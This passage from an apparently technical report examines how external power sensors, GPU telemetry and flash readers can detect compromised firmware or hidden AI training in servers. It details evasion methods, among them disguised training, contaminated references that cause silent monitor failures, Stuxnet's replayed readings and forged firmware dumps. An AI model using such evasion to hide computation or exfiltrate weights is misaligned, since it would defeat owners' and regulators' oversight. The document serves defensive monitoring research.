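*PowerAlert* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) moved the measurement outside the computer, using a current loop around the processor's power line in a PC with an AMD Athlon 64. The prototype's checking device was a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. For each check, the device sends the PC a different randomly generated program that hashes small parts of the operating system's kernel. Because the program changes, an attacker can't rely on an evasion prepared for an earlier one.

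The current has a recognisable level at each stage:

| Stage | Current |
|---|---|
| Idle | 0.87 A |
| Sending or receiving data | 1.36 A |
| Running the checksum program | 1.58 A |
| Loading the program | 2.34 A |

The device checks that these levels occur in the right order and last as long as expected. Its timing model for the checksum had an average error of about 5 microseconds. An attacker who redirects the program to a clean copy of the kernel must add at least four instructions to every pass through the loop, which makes the 1.58 A stage last too long.

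Each check takes only 0.9 ms, but it covers just 2,331 bytes of a kernel that occupies about 200 megabytes. The chance that one check includes a particular altered byte is about 1 in 90,000. With one check per minute for ten days, the chance of including that byte at least once is about 15%. A check is more likely to include part of a larger alteration. Fawaz and colleagues simulated the contest between attacker and checker instead of testing it on the PC, and found that a cautious attacker might have to stay inactive up to 70% of the time. They also assumed that the attacker does not modify firmware, so PowerAlert provides a method for a firmware monitor but no evidence that one would work.

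#### Emissions as the evidence

Sehatbakhsh and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls all the code on the device. Their receiver checks how soon the Arduino starts the checksum after the challenge, how long each pass through the loop takes, and how soon the answer arrives after the last pass.

This covers both main ways of cheating. Redirecting the checksum to a clean copy of the memory slows the loop and shifts the peaks. Removing the malicious code before the checksum leaves the loop unchanged, but in the test it delayed the start by about 8 ms, exceeding the 2 ms limit. Forwarding the task to another device over Wi-Fi took at least 0.8 ms, a delay the receiver also detected.

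The perfect score in the table is encouraging, but ten runs per attack is a small sample. A detector that catches only 75% of attacks would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. False alarms rose sharply after two hours because the Arduino's clock had drifted, and stopped when the researchers measured the peaks relative to the clock's actual frequency. One receiver could serve eight boards at a cost of about $10 per board, but with 16 boards there was too much noise.

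### From one board to a server

An AI server contains many more chips than those eight Arduinos, and most of them run at the same time. Research on UEFI firmware has mostly used other methods. *SoK* (2023), a survey of UEFI security, lists memory monitoring, log audits and code analysis among its detection methods, but not power or electromagnetic measurement. *Peacock* (2026) records what UEFI firmware does, but from inside the firmware, and relies on a TPM to protect the records.

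The biggest difficulty is that the BMC shares a power supply with the rest of the server. If the BMC draws 5 W and an implant changes that by 1%, the difference is 0.05 W, while a DGX B300 can draw 14.5 kW. Thummala and colleagues' equipment divided its measuring range into 1,024 steps. If that range had to cover the whole server, each step would be about 14 W, nearly three times what the BMC draws. On the BMC's own supply line, with a range of 5 W, each step would be about 0.005 W, and the implant would change the reading by about ten steps.

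A more precise instrument at the server's power cable would not solve this. If the power use of the other parts varies randomly by 100 W between readings, averaging that variation down to the implant's 0.05 W takes (100 / 0.05)² = 4 million readings, or 16 seconds at the 250,000 readings per second used in WattsUpDoc. But this calculation assumes independent readings, and an AI job's power use can rise and fall over seconds or minutes. Averaging does not remove such slow changes. An implant that is active for a thousandth of a second would also affect only 250 readings, far fewer than the 4 million needed.

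Useful sensors would therefore have to sit close to the parts they monitor, so each server would need several, and probably some changes to its circuit board. Voltage regulators and capacitors between the power cable and the chip also smooth out fast changes in power draw, so a sensor on the chip's side of them should pick up more detail. *Attestation Waves* (2021) uses a voltage sensor on the same chip as the processor, but a sensor there is not fully separate from the device it checks.

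The BMC is probably the best place to start. It does a limited range of jobs, and it boots before the main processors and accelerators, when the power supply is relatively quiet. An owner could also restart it and compare the start-up with the reference. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues' method detected a single added instruction on a 1 GHz ARM board running Linux, which is fairly similar to the computer inside many BMCs. The method requires the device's firmware to include the checksum program, which the manufacturer would have to add, or the owner could if the BMC runs OpenBMC.

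UEFI start-up looks harder to monitor. The GPUs, drives and fans start at around the same time, and the firmware's work depends on which memory modules and cards it finds, so replacing a card could change the reference measurement. Some alterations may also have little effect on the signal. For example, skipping a signature check might shorten a start-up that can take minutes by only a few milliseconds, and a sensor would probably miss that unless it could isolate the moment of the check.

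## What have external sensors on AI accelerators detected?

External sensors have detected AI training on a single GPU very reliably, usually even when it was disguised as another workload. Researchers ran these experiments with international AI agreements in mind, so they tested whether sensors could identify a GPU's workload and did not test for altered firmware.

The results are still relevant to firmware compromise because a probe on the power cable does not depend on what the GPU reports about itself. An attacker who controls the GPU's firmware might be able to falsify its reported power draw, temperature and activity.

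### Why a GPU's own readings can be false

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have power sensors on the circuit board. Programs on the host can read these sensors and other measurements through a management library called NVML. Readings that a device reports about itself are called telemetry.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, by Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp, points out that whoever operates the GPU controls the software that reads this telemetry. A dishonest operator could invent values, or record the telemetry of a permitted job and replay it while running a different one. A better detector would not catch the replay, because the data came from a permitted job.

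According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, some of the company's GPUs have an internal processor, with its own firmware, that handles initialisation and management tasks by default. An implant in that firmware would probably be well placed to change the readings the GPU reports.

Software that manages many GPUs generally accepts reported information about them as true. NVIDIA's *Fake GPU Operator (Development / Testing)* describes a tool that makes such software detect GPUs that do not exist, so developers can test their programs without buying hardware. The tool is harmless, but an attacker could try to produce a similar effect.

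*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) mentions hobbyists who alter the sensing resistors on a GPU's circuit board so that the GPU can exceed its power limit. This presumably works because the GPU's own power sensor then reads too low. The alteration requires physical access, and a separate meter on the power cable would still show the true current.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) makes the same case for sensors outside the chip, but finds that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computation a GPU could do.

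### Telling training from other work

Training has a recognisable repeating pattern. In each step, the model makes predictions (the forward pass), then the GPU calculates how each parameter should change (the backward pass) and changes them (the optimizer update). Memory speed probably limits the optimizer update, so the processor is less busy and the current dips. Using a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass.

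Gargiulo and Kulp used their current probe to make 930 five-second recordings of one NVIDIA H200, a data centre GPU. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training. They also covered 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers, copying memory, or leaving the GPU idle. The researchers recorded each workload ten times.

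The detector first decides whether a recording shows AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. It uses 30 features, mostly the share of the signal at different frequencies, and ignores the signal's overall strength. On models it had not seen before, it was right 97% of the time, compared with about 55% for always guessing "training".

The probe took nearly 10 million samples per second, far more than necessary. Almost all the signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers reduced the data to 38,000 samples per second. The lower rate would make it more practical to put a sensor on every accelerator.

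On-chip telemetry contains much of the same information. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine values from NVML once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their detector identified training with 98.2% accuracy over about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models. This is higher than the probe's score, but the telemetry detector only had to distinguish training from everything else, while the probe's detector had to choose among three classes, so the difference does not show that telemetry is better.

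Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the readings are trustworthy. They call for a tamper-resistant way to read the values, signatures on the data sent to the verifier, and a secure start-up for the monitoring software. To protect the readings, they suggest options such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware or a path through firmware verified at start-up. These options would help against an operator who controls only the host, but much less against someone who has compromised the firmware after it started.

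### Training in disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways an operator could disguise training as inference. These slow training down, break up its most recognisable stage, or mix it with decoy inference. All four reduce training speed, by 28 to 69% in the cases the researchers measured.

Researchers made 680 recordings of AI training disguised in four different ways. To simulate a disguise that nobody had anticipated, they trained a detector on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, holding out each disguise in turn. For three of the four, the detector caught at least 99% of the recordings.

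The exception hid low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that changes only a small number of parameters, among a lot of inference. The detector caught it only 48 to 88% of the time. The optimizer update took up about 1% of each five-second recording, so it had little effect on features calculated over the whole recording.

The researchers repaired this by adding a rule that looks for the brief dip itself:

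dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal's strength / its median strength)

If the median is 100 units and the lowest average is 32, the depth is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, the typical value for this disguise. An idle GPU can also produce a dip, so the rule also checks that most of the signal during the dip is at low frequencies. Adding this rule raised detection to at least 98%.

This is an improvement, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to catch a disguise they had already seen, so the result gives little evidence of how well the detector would handle a new one. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set its threshold.

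Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises more extensively. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises against the current detector and then retrained it on them, ending with 20 families of disguise. When they tested the detector on a family left out of its training data, accuracy averaged 92.2%. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote this average as 98.2%, which is the overall accuracy.) The lowest accuracy was 42.6%, again for LoRA hidden among inference, this time with an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the detector.

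After retraining on examples of a disguise, the detector caught every case of it. The main weakness in both studies therefore appears to be unfamiliar disguises. This is a problem for firmware monitoring because an owner will rarely have a copy of the implant to train the detector on.

### Learning only the permitted work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, by Tom Kimpson, describes a method that does not need such examples. The operator declares what the GPU will run, and the verifier records the current during that work. Any later current that looks different from the recording raises an alarm. This is probably the most useful approach for detecting compromised firmware, because an owner can record how genuine firmware behaves without knowing how an implant will behave.

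Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work came from a single small language model with 168 million parameters, and consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The check works as follows:

1. Divide the recording into five-second windows and calculate 25 features for each.
2. Fit an isolation forest to windows of declared work. This method divides the data again and again at random and counts how many divisions it takes to separate one window from the others. Unusual windows separate quickly and get a high score.
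3. Score a second set of declared recordings and set the threshold so that 5% of them are above it.
4. Start a new window every second during monitoring, and raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

The main test used recordings from a day that Kimpson had kept separate. They contained 192 episodes, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, in which training alternated with declared inference. Kimpson excluded four episodes that the recording cut short, and the check detected the other 188 with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

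These results are excellent, but slightly less impressive than they look. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on at the start, presumably left over from the previous episode, and Kimpson counted these as detections. The median of 3.0 seconds excludes these 47 episodes.

The other detail is that the GPU was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. It generated text for only 0.475 hours, with no false alarms. If alarms occur at random, the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with seeing none is about 3 divided by the observation time:

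3.0 / 0.475 hours = 6.3 false alarms per hour, with 95% confidence

The true rate may be far lower, but half an hour is too short to tell. Even a low rate could create a lot of work for an operator with thousands of GPUs.

The check also flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each of five disguises, mostly on recordings made while Kimpson was developing it. The margin was thin, though, with declared windows scoring between 0.39 and 0.68, and undisguised training, non-AI work and training that ran alongside inference scoring between 0.66 and 0.71.

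| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the readings | Probe on the power cable | The GPU's own telemetry | Probe on the power cable |
| Samples per second | About 10 million | 1 | About 200,000 |
| Hardware | One GPU | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | One GPU |
| Needs examples of training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worst result on an unfamiliar disguise | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule | 42.6% | 99.9%, but the LoRA disguise was not tested |

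Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's approach by training two detectors on their published data and applying them to the new recordings. The detector trained on disguises labelled all of the ordinary prompt reading as training. The one trained without disguises made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one run of hidden training. Kimpson's versions were only 91% accurate on the original data, so the reproduction may explain part of the problem. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a detector will work outside the laboratory that built it, even on the same model of GPU.

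An alarm from Kimpson's check means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared but ordinary non-AI programs. A firmware monitor of this kind might also raise an alarm for a legitimate update.

### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on its reference, which has two parts. The check learns what declared work looks like from one part and gets its threshold from the other. Kimpson deliberately damaged each part and found two kinds of failure. In a loud failure, the check raises alarms during declared work, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and raises no alarms during declared work.

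| Reference | Hidden episodes | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 detected | One false alarm | None |
| Contains only text generation | 164 of 188 began with an alarm already on | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Learned only text generation, but used idle recordings to help set the threshold | All 188 missed | No alarms | Silent |

The failure in the last row is worrying because it can happen without anyone cheating. The check had not learned to recognize an idle GPU, so it gave the idle recordings very high scores. Those recordings were also in the set used to determine the threshold, which raised it from 0.63 to 0.79. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor raised no alert.

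A dishonest operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running some training while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson added 18 windows of ordinary training to the 340 windows that set the threshold, so training made up 5.03% of the set (18 of 358). The threshold is the score that 5% of the set exceeds, so it rose into the range of the training scores. Detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell from 100% to zero.

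A verifier can look for silent failures by running something that should set off the alarm and checking that it does (a positive control). With the reference in the table's last row, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so one such test would expose the fault.

The same test would not expose the contaminated threshold, because the monitor with that threshold still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run completely. When training made up 7% of the other part of the reference, the monitor missed all of a new run of full training but still caught all of a LoRA run, so a control that used LoRA would have passed.

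Kimpson concludes that a control must resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work it represents does. For firmware, the equivalent would be a harmless test implant that does very little. An owner who tested only with a noisy implant could become falsely confident.

Honest references can also go out of date. In a rough check, references recorded during a few minutes of text generation flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends spreading the recordings over several sessions.

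### Checking GPU programs from inside the chip

Recognising a type of workload is a fairly coarse test, because a training run would still look like training if an implant changed a few of the model's calculations. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing for this kind of tampering by checking whether each program on a GPU runs as it did in a trusted recording.

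ShadowScope reads the GPU's performance counters, which are circuits that count events such as instructions executed and memory reads. These counts usually vary between runs of the same job, because thousands of small tasks compete for the GPU's resources. The researchers therefore added short marker programs before and after each program in a job. The markers divide the recording into segments, and ShadowScope compares each segment with the reference for that segment. It raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

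They tested it on two NVIDIA GPUs, with two attacks on each:

| Attack | GPU | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a program to the attacker's code | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping parts of a neural network, which ruins its predictions | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Corrupting memory through rapid, repeated access | GeForce RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down other programs by blocking memory | GeForce RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

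A workload detector might miss tampering like the second attack, because the GPU is still running inference. Most of the false alarms came from programs that finished so quickly that the counters supplied only a few readings.

However, ShadowScope is much less independent than a current probe. Its counters are on the chip they monitor, and a program on the host collects their values. Almusaddar and colleagues assume that the attacker is a remote user without special privileges who cannot tamper with the counters. That assumption is reasonable for the attacks they tested, but it would be a poor one for a firmware implant, which might be able to change what the counters measure or what the host receives.

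A proposed hardware version would do the comparison inside the GPU, without the host. Firmware could still change the settings that determine which events are counted. So far the design exists only in a simulation of the GTX 480, a 2010 GPU, where it slowed programs by 4.6% on average.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending the GPU puzzles and timing its answers, which removes the need to trust NVIDIA's telemetry or firmware. The answers take measurably longer if the GPU is secretly running another workload. However, the suspect GPU still has to run the puzzles, much as in the timed checks on network cards.

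### From one GPU to a data centre

Both current-probe studies used one H200 at a time, while the largest training runs use many thousands of accelerators. Kimpson's language model was tiny by current standards. Nobody has shown that a reference from one GPU works on another of the same type, or that one probe can monitor several GPUs at once. The probe missed the current the GPU draws through its motherboard slot, although this is usually a small share of the total.

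Detectors that use telemetry may work on GPU models they weren't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly trained their detector on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth. Accuracy on undisguised workloads was above 99% every time. They also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, partly because training creates distinctive traffic between GPUs.

A more serious limit is that the disguises in the two probe studies did not adapt to the detector. A real attacker would presumably try one, see whether it worked, and adjust it. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, an attacker who could examine the detector got past it up to 94% of the time, until the researchers retrained it. Kimpson's check might hold up better because imitating declared work is harder than merely not looking like training, but nobody has tested it against an attacker who adapts.

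For whole data centres, the evidence comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training steps, roughly one per second, in simulated power draw. Because the pace of real training varies slightly, their method tracks changes in the rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate, and needed only two power readings per second.

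The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale experiments, training with this disguise needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same quality.

This method is promising for detecting large training runs but not much help for finding compromised firmware. It relies on thousands of accelerators speeding up and slowing down together, and there is no reason to expect an implant in one BMC or GPU to produce that pattern.

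### Comparing reported and measured power

The most direct test for compromised firmware would compare what a device reports with what an outside sensor measures at the same moment. If a GPU reports 300 W while its power cables deliver 450 W, either a sensor is faulty or something has falsified the report. This test doesn't require examples of implants or a list of permitted workloads. A similar comparison, between a host's list of network connections and a network card's own counts, exposed the Reptile rootkit.

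The nearest thing to this test is an appendix in Rahman and Tajdari's paper. They plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 GPU into a smart plug that measured its total power, and compared this with the power that the GPU reported. They collected 13,571 pairs of readings over 49 runs. For the 13 workloads without a disguise, the relationship was:

power at the wall = 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 W

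The rest of the computer used roughly 76 W. For example, when the GPU reported 250 W, the reading at the plug should have been about 319 W. The typical error was 38 W, so a hidden task using an extra 20 W would have been hard to notice in any one reading.

Some of the disguises kept the main processor busy as well as the GPU. In those runs, the gap between the wall reading and the reported GPU power grew from the usual 68–80 W to 180–230 W. The outside meter therefore detected activity that was missing from the GPU's telemetry. However, the extra power was going to the main processor, and Rahman and Tajdari did not falsify any readings or alter any firmware.

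Other researchers have made similar comparisons for energy accounting. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a calibrated meter on the four power supplies of a server with four H100 GPUs. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) also compares reported GPU power with readings at the wall, on two devices. Both papers aimed to find out how accurate sensors are when they have not been tampered with.

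GPUs' built-in power sensors can be quite inaccurate even when nobody has tampered with them. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found errors of up to about 5%, which is 35 W on a GPU drawing 700 W. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power during only a quarter of the running time. One A100 reported values from 80 to 200 W for repeated runs of the same short program. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA GPUs update their power readings only about ten times per second.

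Comparing short bursts would therefore cause many false alarms. Averages over several minutes should work better, and measuring each card's usual error in advance would help if the error is stable. Neither method would detect an implant that runs for only a few milliseconds at a time.

A proper test would have four stages:

1. Record reported and measured power on a device with genuine firmware, over several days and many workloads, to learn how far they normally differ.
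2. Install altered firmware that does extra work and under-reports the power. In separate runs, install firmware that does the same extra work but reports the power correctly.
3. Give the recordings to analysts who do not know which firmware was running.
4. Measure detections and false alarms for different amounts of extra power, then repeat the test on other devices and after legitimate updates.

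Nobody appears to have published a test of whether external sensors can detect compromised firmware on a GPU or a BMC. Recent NVIDIA data centre GPUs accept only signed firmware, so outside researchers would need NVIDIA's help or an unpatched flaw to install a modified version. Researchers can build OpenBMC firmware themselves, so a BMC that runs it would probably be easier to test, as long as the server lets them install their build.

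It is important that the firmware in the second stage reports correctly, because comparing the two power readings only detects false reports. If an implant copies data and the GPU still reports the extra power accurately, the readings agree. The owner would then need a reference for how much power the declared work should use, and the extra power would have to be large enough to distinguish from normal variation.

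## What can a monitor establish when the device it watches is compromised?

A monitor can detect many kinds of tampering on a device that an attacker fully controls if it relies on measurements the attacker can't falsify, but no monitor can detect tampering that leaves its measurements unchanged. An owner can also set an upper limit on two kinds of harm, hidden computation and the theft of large files, without detecting the attacker.

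### Reported, relayed and outside measurements

The value of a measurement depends on how much of its path the suspect device controls.

A reported value is a figure the device supplies about itself, such as a GPU's power reading. Relayed data comes from elsewhere but reaches the monitor through the device or something the device controls. An outside measurement reaches the monitor without passing through the device.

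| Kind of measurement | Examples in an AI server | What a compromised device can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value | Firmware version shown by a BMC, power reading from a GPU | Invent it, or replay an old one |
| Relayed data | Copy of a flash chip that the BMC passes on, host memory read through settings that the host controls | Replace, omit or delay parts of it |
| Outside measurement | Current in a power cable, traffic at a separate network tap, a flash chip read directly by other equipment | Leave the record alone, but change the behaviour that the sensor records |

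The same measurement can belong in different rows, depending on which part the owner suspects. The network card's traffic counts that exposed the Reptile rootkit were an outside measurement of the host, but they would be only reported values if the attacker were in the card's own firmware.

#### Stuxnet's replayed readings

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of a compromised device reporting false values. The plant used thousands of fragile centrifuges. A protection system closed the valves around any centrifuge that failed, and it also released excess gas pressure. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an early version of Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers that ran this system.

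The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before it interfered with the valves, then played them back in a loop while the real pressure rose. The operators' screens showed the recording, and any automatic alarms would have received it too. *Stuxnet 0.5*, Symantec's analysis of the same version by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the recording as 21 snapshots taken one second apart. The genuine control program kept running, but it received false readings and its commands had no effect.

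Stuxnet probably corrupted relayed data as well. Separate pressure controllers converted the sensors' electrical signals into pressure values and opened the exhaust valves when the pressure was too high. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the controllers' calibration so that any signal counted as normal pressure. The sensors would still have worked correctly.

A later version of the malware raised the speed of the centrifuges from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. This version suspended the normal control program rather than replaying recordings, as many accounts claim, so any display of the speed would have stayed at the last value from before the attack. But Langner notes that experienced staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear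 protection. The sound was a measurement from outside the control system, so the malware had no way to falsify it.

A 21-second recording played in a loop repeats exactly, including the small random variations that real sensors produce. A check for exact repetition might have exposed the recording, but it would not catch a more careful forgery.

#### A forged copy of the firmware

One demonstration of forging relayed data comes much closer to server firmware. HITB's *SENTER Sandman*, a talk summary for the security conference Hack In The Box, describes Smite'em, a program the speakers presented in 2014. It could forge the results of every other tool for copying a computer's UEFI firmware, including the speakers' own earlier tool. MITRE's *Copernicus 2* explains that an attacker who has infected the firmware can use system management mode to intercept attempts to read it.

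The researchers responded with a new tool, Copernicus 2, which uses a security feature of Intel processors to switch off the interrupts that let this firmware run, and then copies the flash chip's contents. This is an improvement, but the copy still passes through the main processor, so the owner has to trust Intel's feature instead of the firmware. With a separate device wired directly to the flash chip, the owner would not have to trust either.

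### The limit on any detector

Suppose a monitor's readings follow the probability distribution P when the device is clean and Q when somebody has tampered with it. The monitor can make two kinds of error, a false alarm on a clean device and a miss on a tampered one. However clever the detector is:

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no reading can come from both. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible readings.

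For example, suppose a sensor gives only three readings:

| Reading | Clean device | Tampered device | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| High | 20% | 30% | 10% |

The total variation distance is half of 20%, or 10%. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the reading is high, its false alarm rate is 20% and its miss rate is 70%, which add up to 90%. No other rule gives a lower total. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a total of 100%, so this sensor is only slightly better than having no sensor.

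Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, apply this standard statistical result to much the same problem, detecting secret radio transmissions. The best possible detector uses both P and Q, but a server's owner rarely knows Q, so real monitors usually do worse than the limit.

A dormant implant barely changes a device's behaviour, so the distance between a power sensor's readings with and without the implant is close to zero. Better analysis software cannot help, because no processing of the same readings can increase that distance. The owner needs a different sensor, more readings, or a task that forces the device to behave differently if an implant is present. For a flash reader that compares every byte of a chip with the published firmware, the distance is 1 for the same implant, provided the implant is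 on that chip.

The limit is also why reported values are such weak evidence. An attacker who controls them effectively chooses Q, and can try to make it match P however much the device has changed.

### Adding up small differences

A sensor can become reliable over many readings even if a single reading is nearly useless. Suppose a monitor calculates the average power in each five-second window, and an implant raises that average by 0.1 standard deviations. Normal variation hides a shift this small in any one window.

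If the windows are independent, the random variation in an average of n windows shrinks by a factor of √n, while the shift stays the same. Relative to the remaining variation, the shift is therefore:

0.1 × √n standard deviations

| Windows | Time | Shift in standard deviations | Lowest possible total of false-alarm and miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 0.1 | 96% |
| 100 | 8 minutes | 1 | 62% |
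| 900 | 75 minutes | 3 | 13% |
| 3,600 | 5 hours | 6 | 0.3% |

The last column assumes that the readings follow a normal distribution. After five hours, a threshold halfway between the clean and tampered averages would give false-alarm and miss rates of about 0.13% each.

That is excellent for one device but may not be good enough for a data centre. A data centre with 10,000 clean devices would get about 13 false alarms every five hours. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five would reduce that to about one every ten weeks, but the monitor would then miss 16% of tampered devices in any five-hour period.

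Gathering evidence over time also lets a monitor limit a patient attacker. Bash and colleagues proved that a sender hiding in steady random noise can send only about √n bits in n uses of a channel. Sending a thousand times as much data at the same risk of detection therefore takes about a million times as long. A sender who exceeds the √n limit will eventually be detected, or the receiver will be unable to decode the message.

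#### Why the real world is less generous

All these figures assume independent windows and a known, constant average for the clean device. Real power readings probably satisfy neither condition.

If a GPU draws more power than usual in one window, it will often do so in the next, because the same job is still running. Suppose neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.9, which fades gradually over longer gaps. The 3,600 windows are then worth only about as much as 190 independent ones:

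3,600 × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 190

The shift after five hours is about 1.4 standard deviations instead of 6, and reaching 6 would take 95 hours.

Drift is worse because taking more readings does not remove it. Suppose changes in room temperature move a clean device's average up or down by as much as 0.1 standard deviations. A clean device on a warm day can then produce the same readings as a tampered device on an ordinary day. After five hours the monitor has measured the average very precisely, but it still can't determine whether temperature or tampering caused the change.

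*SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) explains that if the noise level is known only to within a range, a receiver cannot reliably detect a signal below a certain strength, however long it listens. Radio engineers call this limit an SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) wall. The average of a power monitor's reference recordings is similarly uncertain, even if nobody has contaminated them, because they come from a limited period.

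An owner can reduce drift by recording temperature along with power, or by comparing a device with identical ones running the same job in the same room. The comparison would remove changes that affect all the devices equally, including any evidence of an attack that altered them all in the same way.

### Which monitor could detect what

The table covers five kinds of tampering separately. A real attack may involve several, and a monitor needs to detect only one of them.

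| Tampering | Direct flash reader | Memory monitor | Power or emission sensor | Outside network tap | Re-running work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image in flash | Yes | Possibly, once the code loads | Only if the altered code runs and changes the signal | No | No |
| Code altered only in memory | No | Yes, in areas it can read | Only if the signal changes | No | Only if results change |
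| Dormant implant | Yes, if stored on that chip | Possibly, if loaded | Probably not, except during a timed task | No | No |
| Data being sent out | No | Possibly | Unlikely | Yes, if it covers that exit | No |
| Subtly wrong computation | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Yes, if the sample includes an affected result |

An altered firmware image in flash is the easiest compromise to detect, because a monitor that reads the chip directly can raise an alarm if even one byte of code differs from the expected image. This method's main weakness is the settings area, which legitimately differs between servers. A root of trust that checks the chip at start-up should detect the same changes if its own checking code is sound.

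Both of these checks pass if an attacker alters code only in memory. A monitor that reads memory could detect the change in the host's main memory if it can work out what the raw data represents, but it normally cannot read the BMC's memory. An owner can at least remove such a change by restarting the server and cutting its standby power.

A dormant implant is the hardest case for a monitor that measures behaviour. According to McDonald and colleagues, the early version of Stuxnet typically spent about 30 days confirming that the plant was running normally before attacking. It also required at least one group of centrifuges to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for more than 297 days combined. A two-week test of a new controller would have ended before any attack began. A direct flash reader doesn't have to wait for the implant to act, and neither does a timed memory checksum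 of the kind that researchers tested on small boards.

Data leaving a server has to cross a wire, so a tap outside the server is the natural monitor. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a simple rule: match every message that leaves a server running an AI model with a request that came in. An implant that sends data without a request would break this rule. The rule doesn't detect stolen data hidden inside a legitimate answer, so the paper's main proposal is to verify the answers themselves.

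Subtly wrong computation may leave no trace in power use, memory or traffic volume. The most direct test is to repeat some of the work on hardware that the attacker does not control and compare the results. If an implant alters one answer in 1,000, re-running 3,000 randomly chosen answers gives a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Detecting an implant that alters only answers to rare questions could require a far larger sample. Different GPUs can round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow small discrepancies, and some tampering may be small enough to go undetected. The second machine also needs its own clean copy of the input. If a compromised drive altered the training data, and both machines use the data from that drive, they will produce the same wrong result.

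### How much hidden computation a power meter rules out

An owner who can't tell whether a GPU is doing hidden work may still be able to establish an upper bound on the amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate this bound for a GPU whose operator declares one job and may secretly run another. They assume the power meter is trustworthy and the declared job ran.

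Every operation uses energy, so total energy should limit total work, but the energy per operation varies. Measurements on an NVIDIA A100 ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format (how many bits the GPU uses for each number), but even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

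The meter therefore has to allow for the declared job using the higher amount. If the job really used less, the difference could have paid for something else. The GPU's idle power, which varied by about 41 W after an allowance for error in the readings, adds more uncertainty. This gives an energy limit:

hidden work ≤ (uncertainty in the declared job's energy + uncertainty in idle energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

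The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared job leaves free, and the smaller limit applies. The researchers call this limit β and express it as a share of the work the GPU could do at full capacity in the declared format.

In the worst case, the declared job uses 42% of the GPU's capacity. The energy limit is then:

2.14 × 0.42 + 0.26 = 1.16

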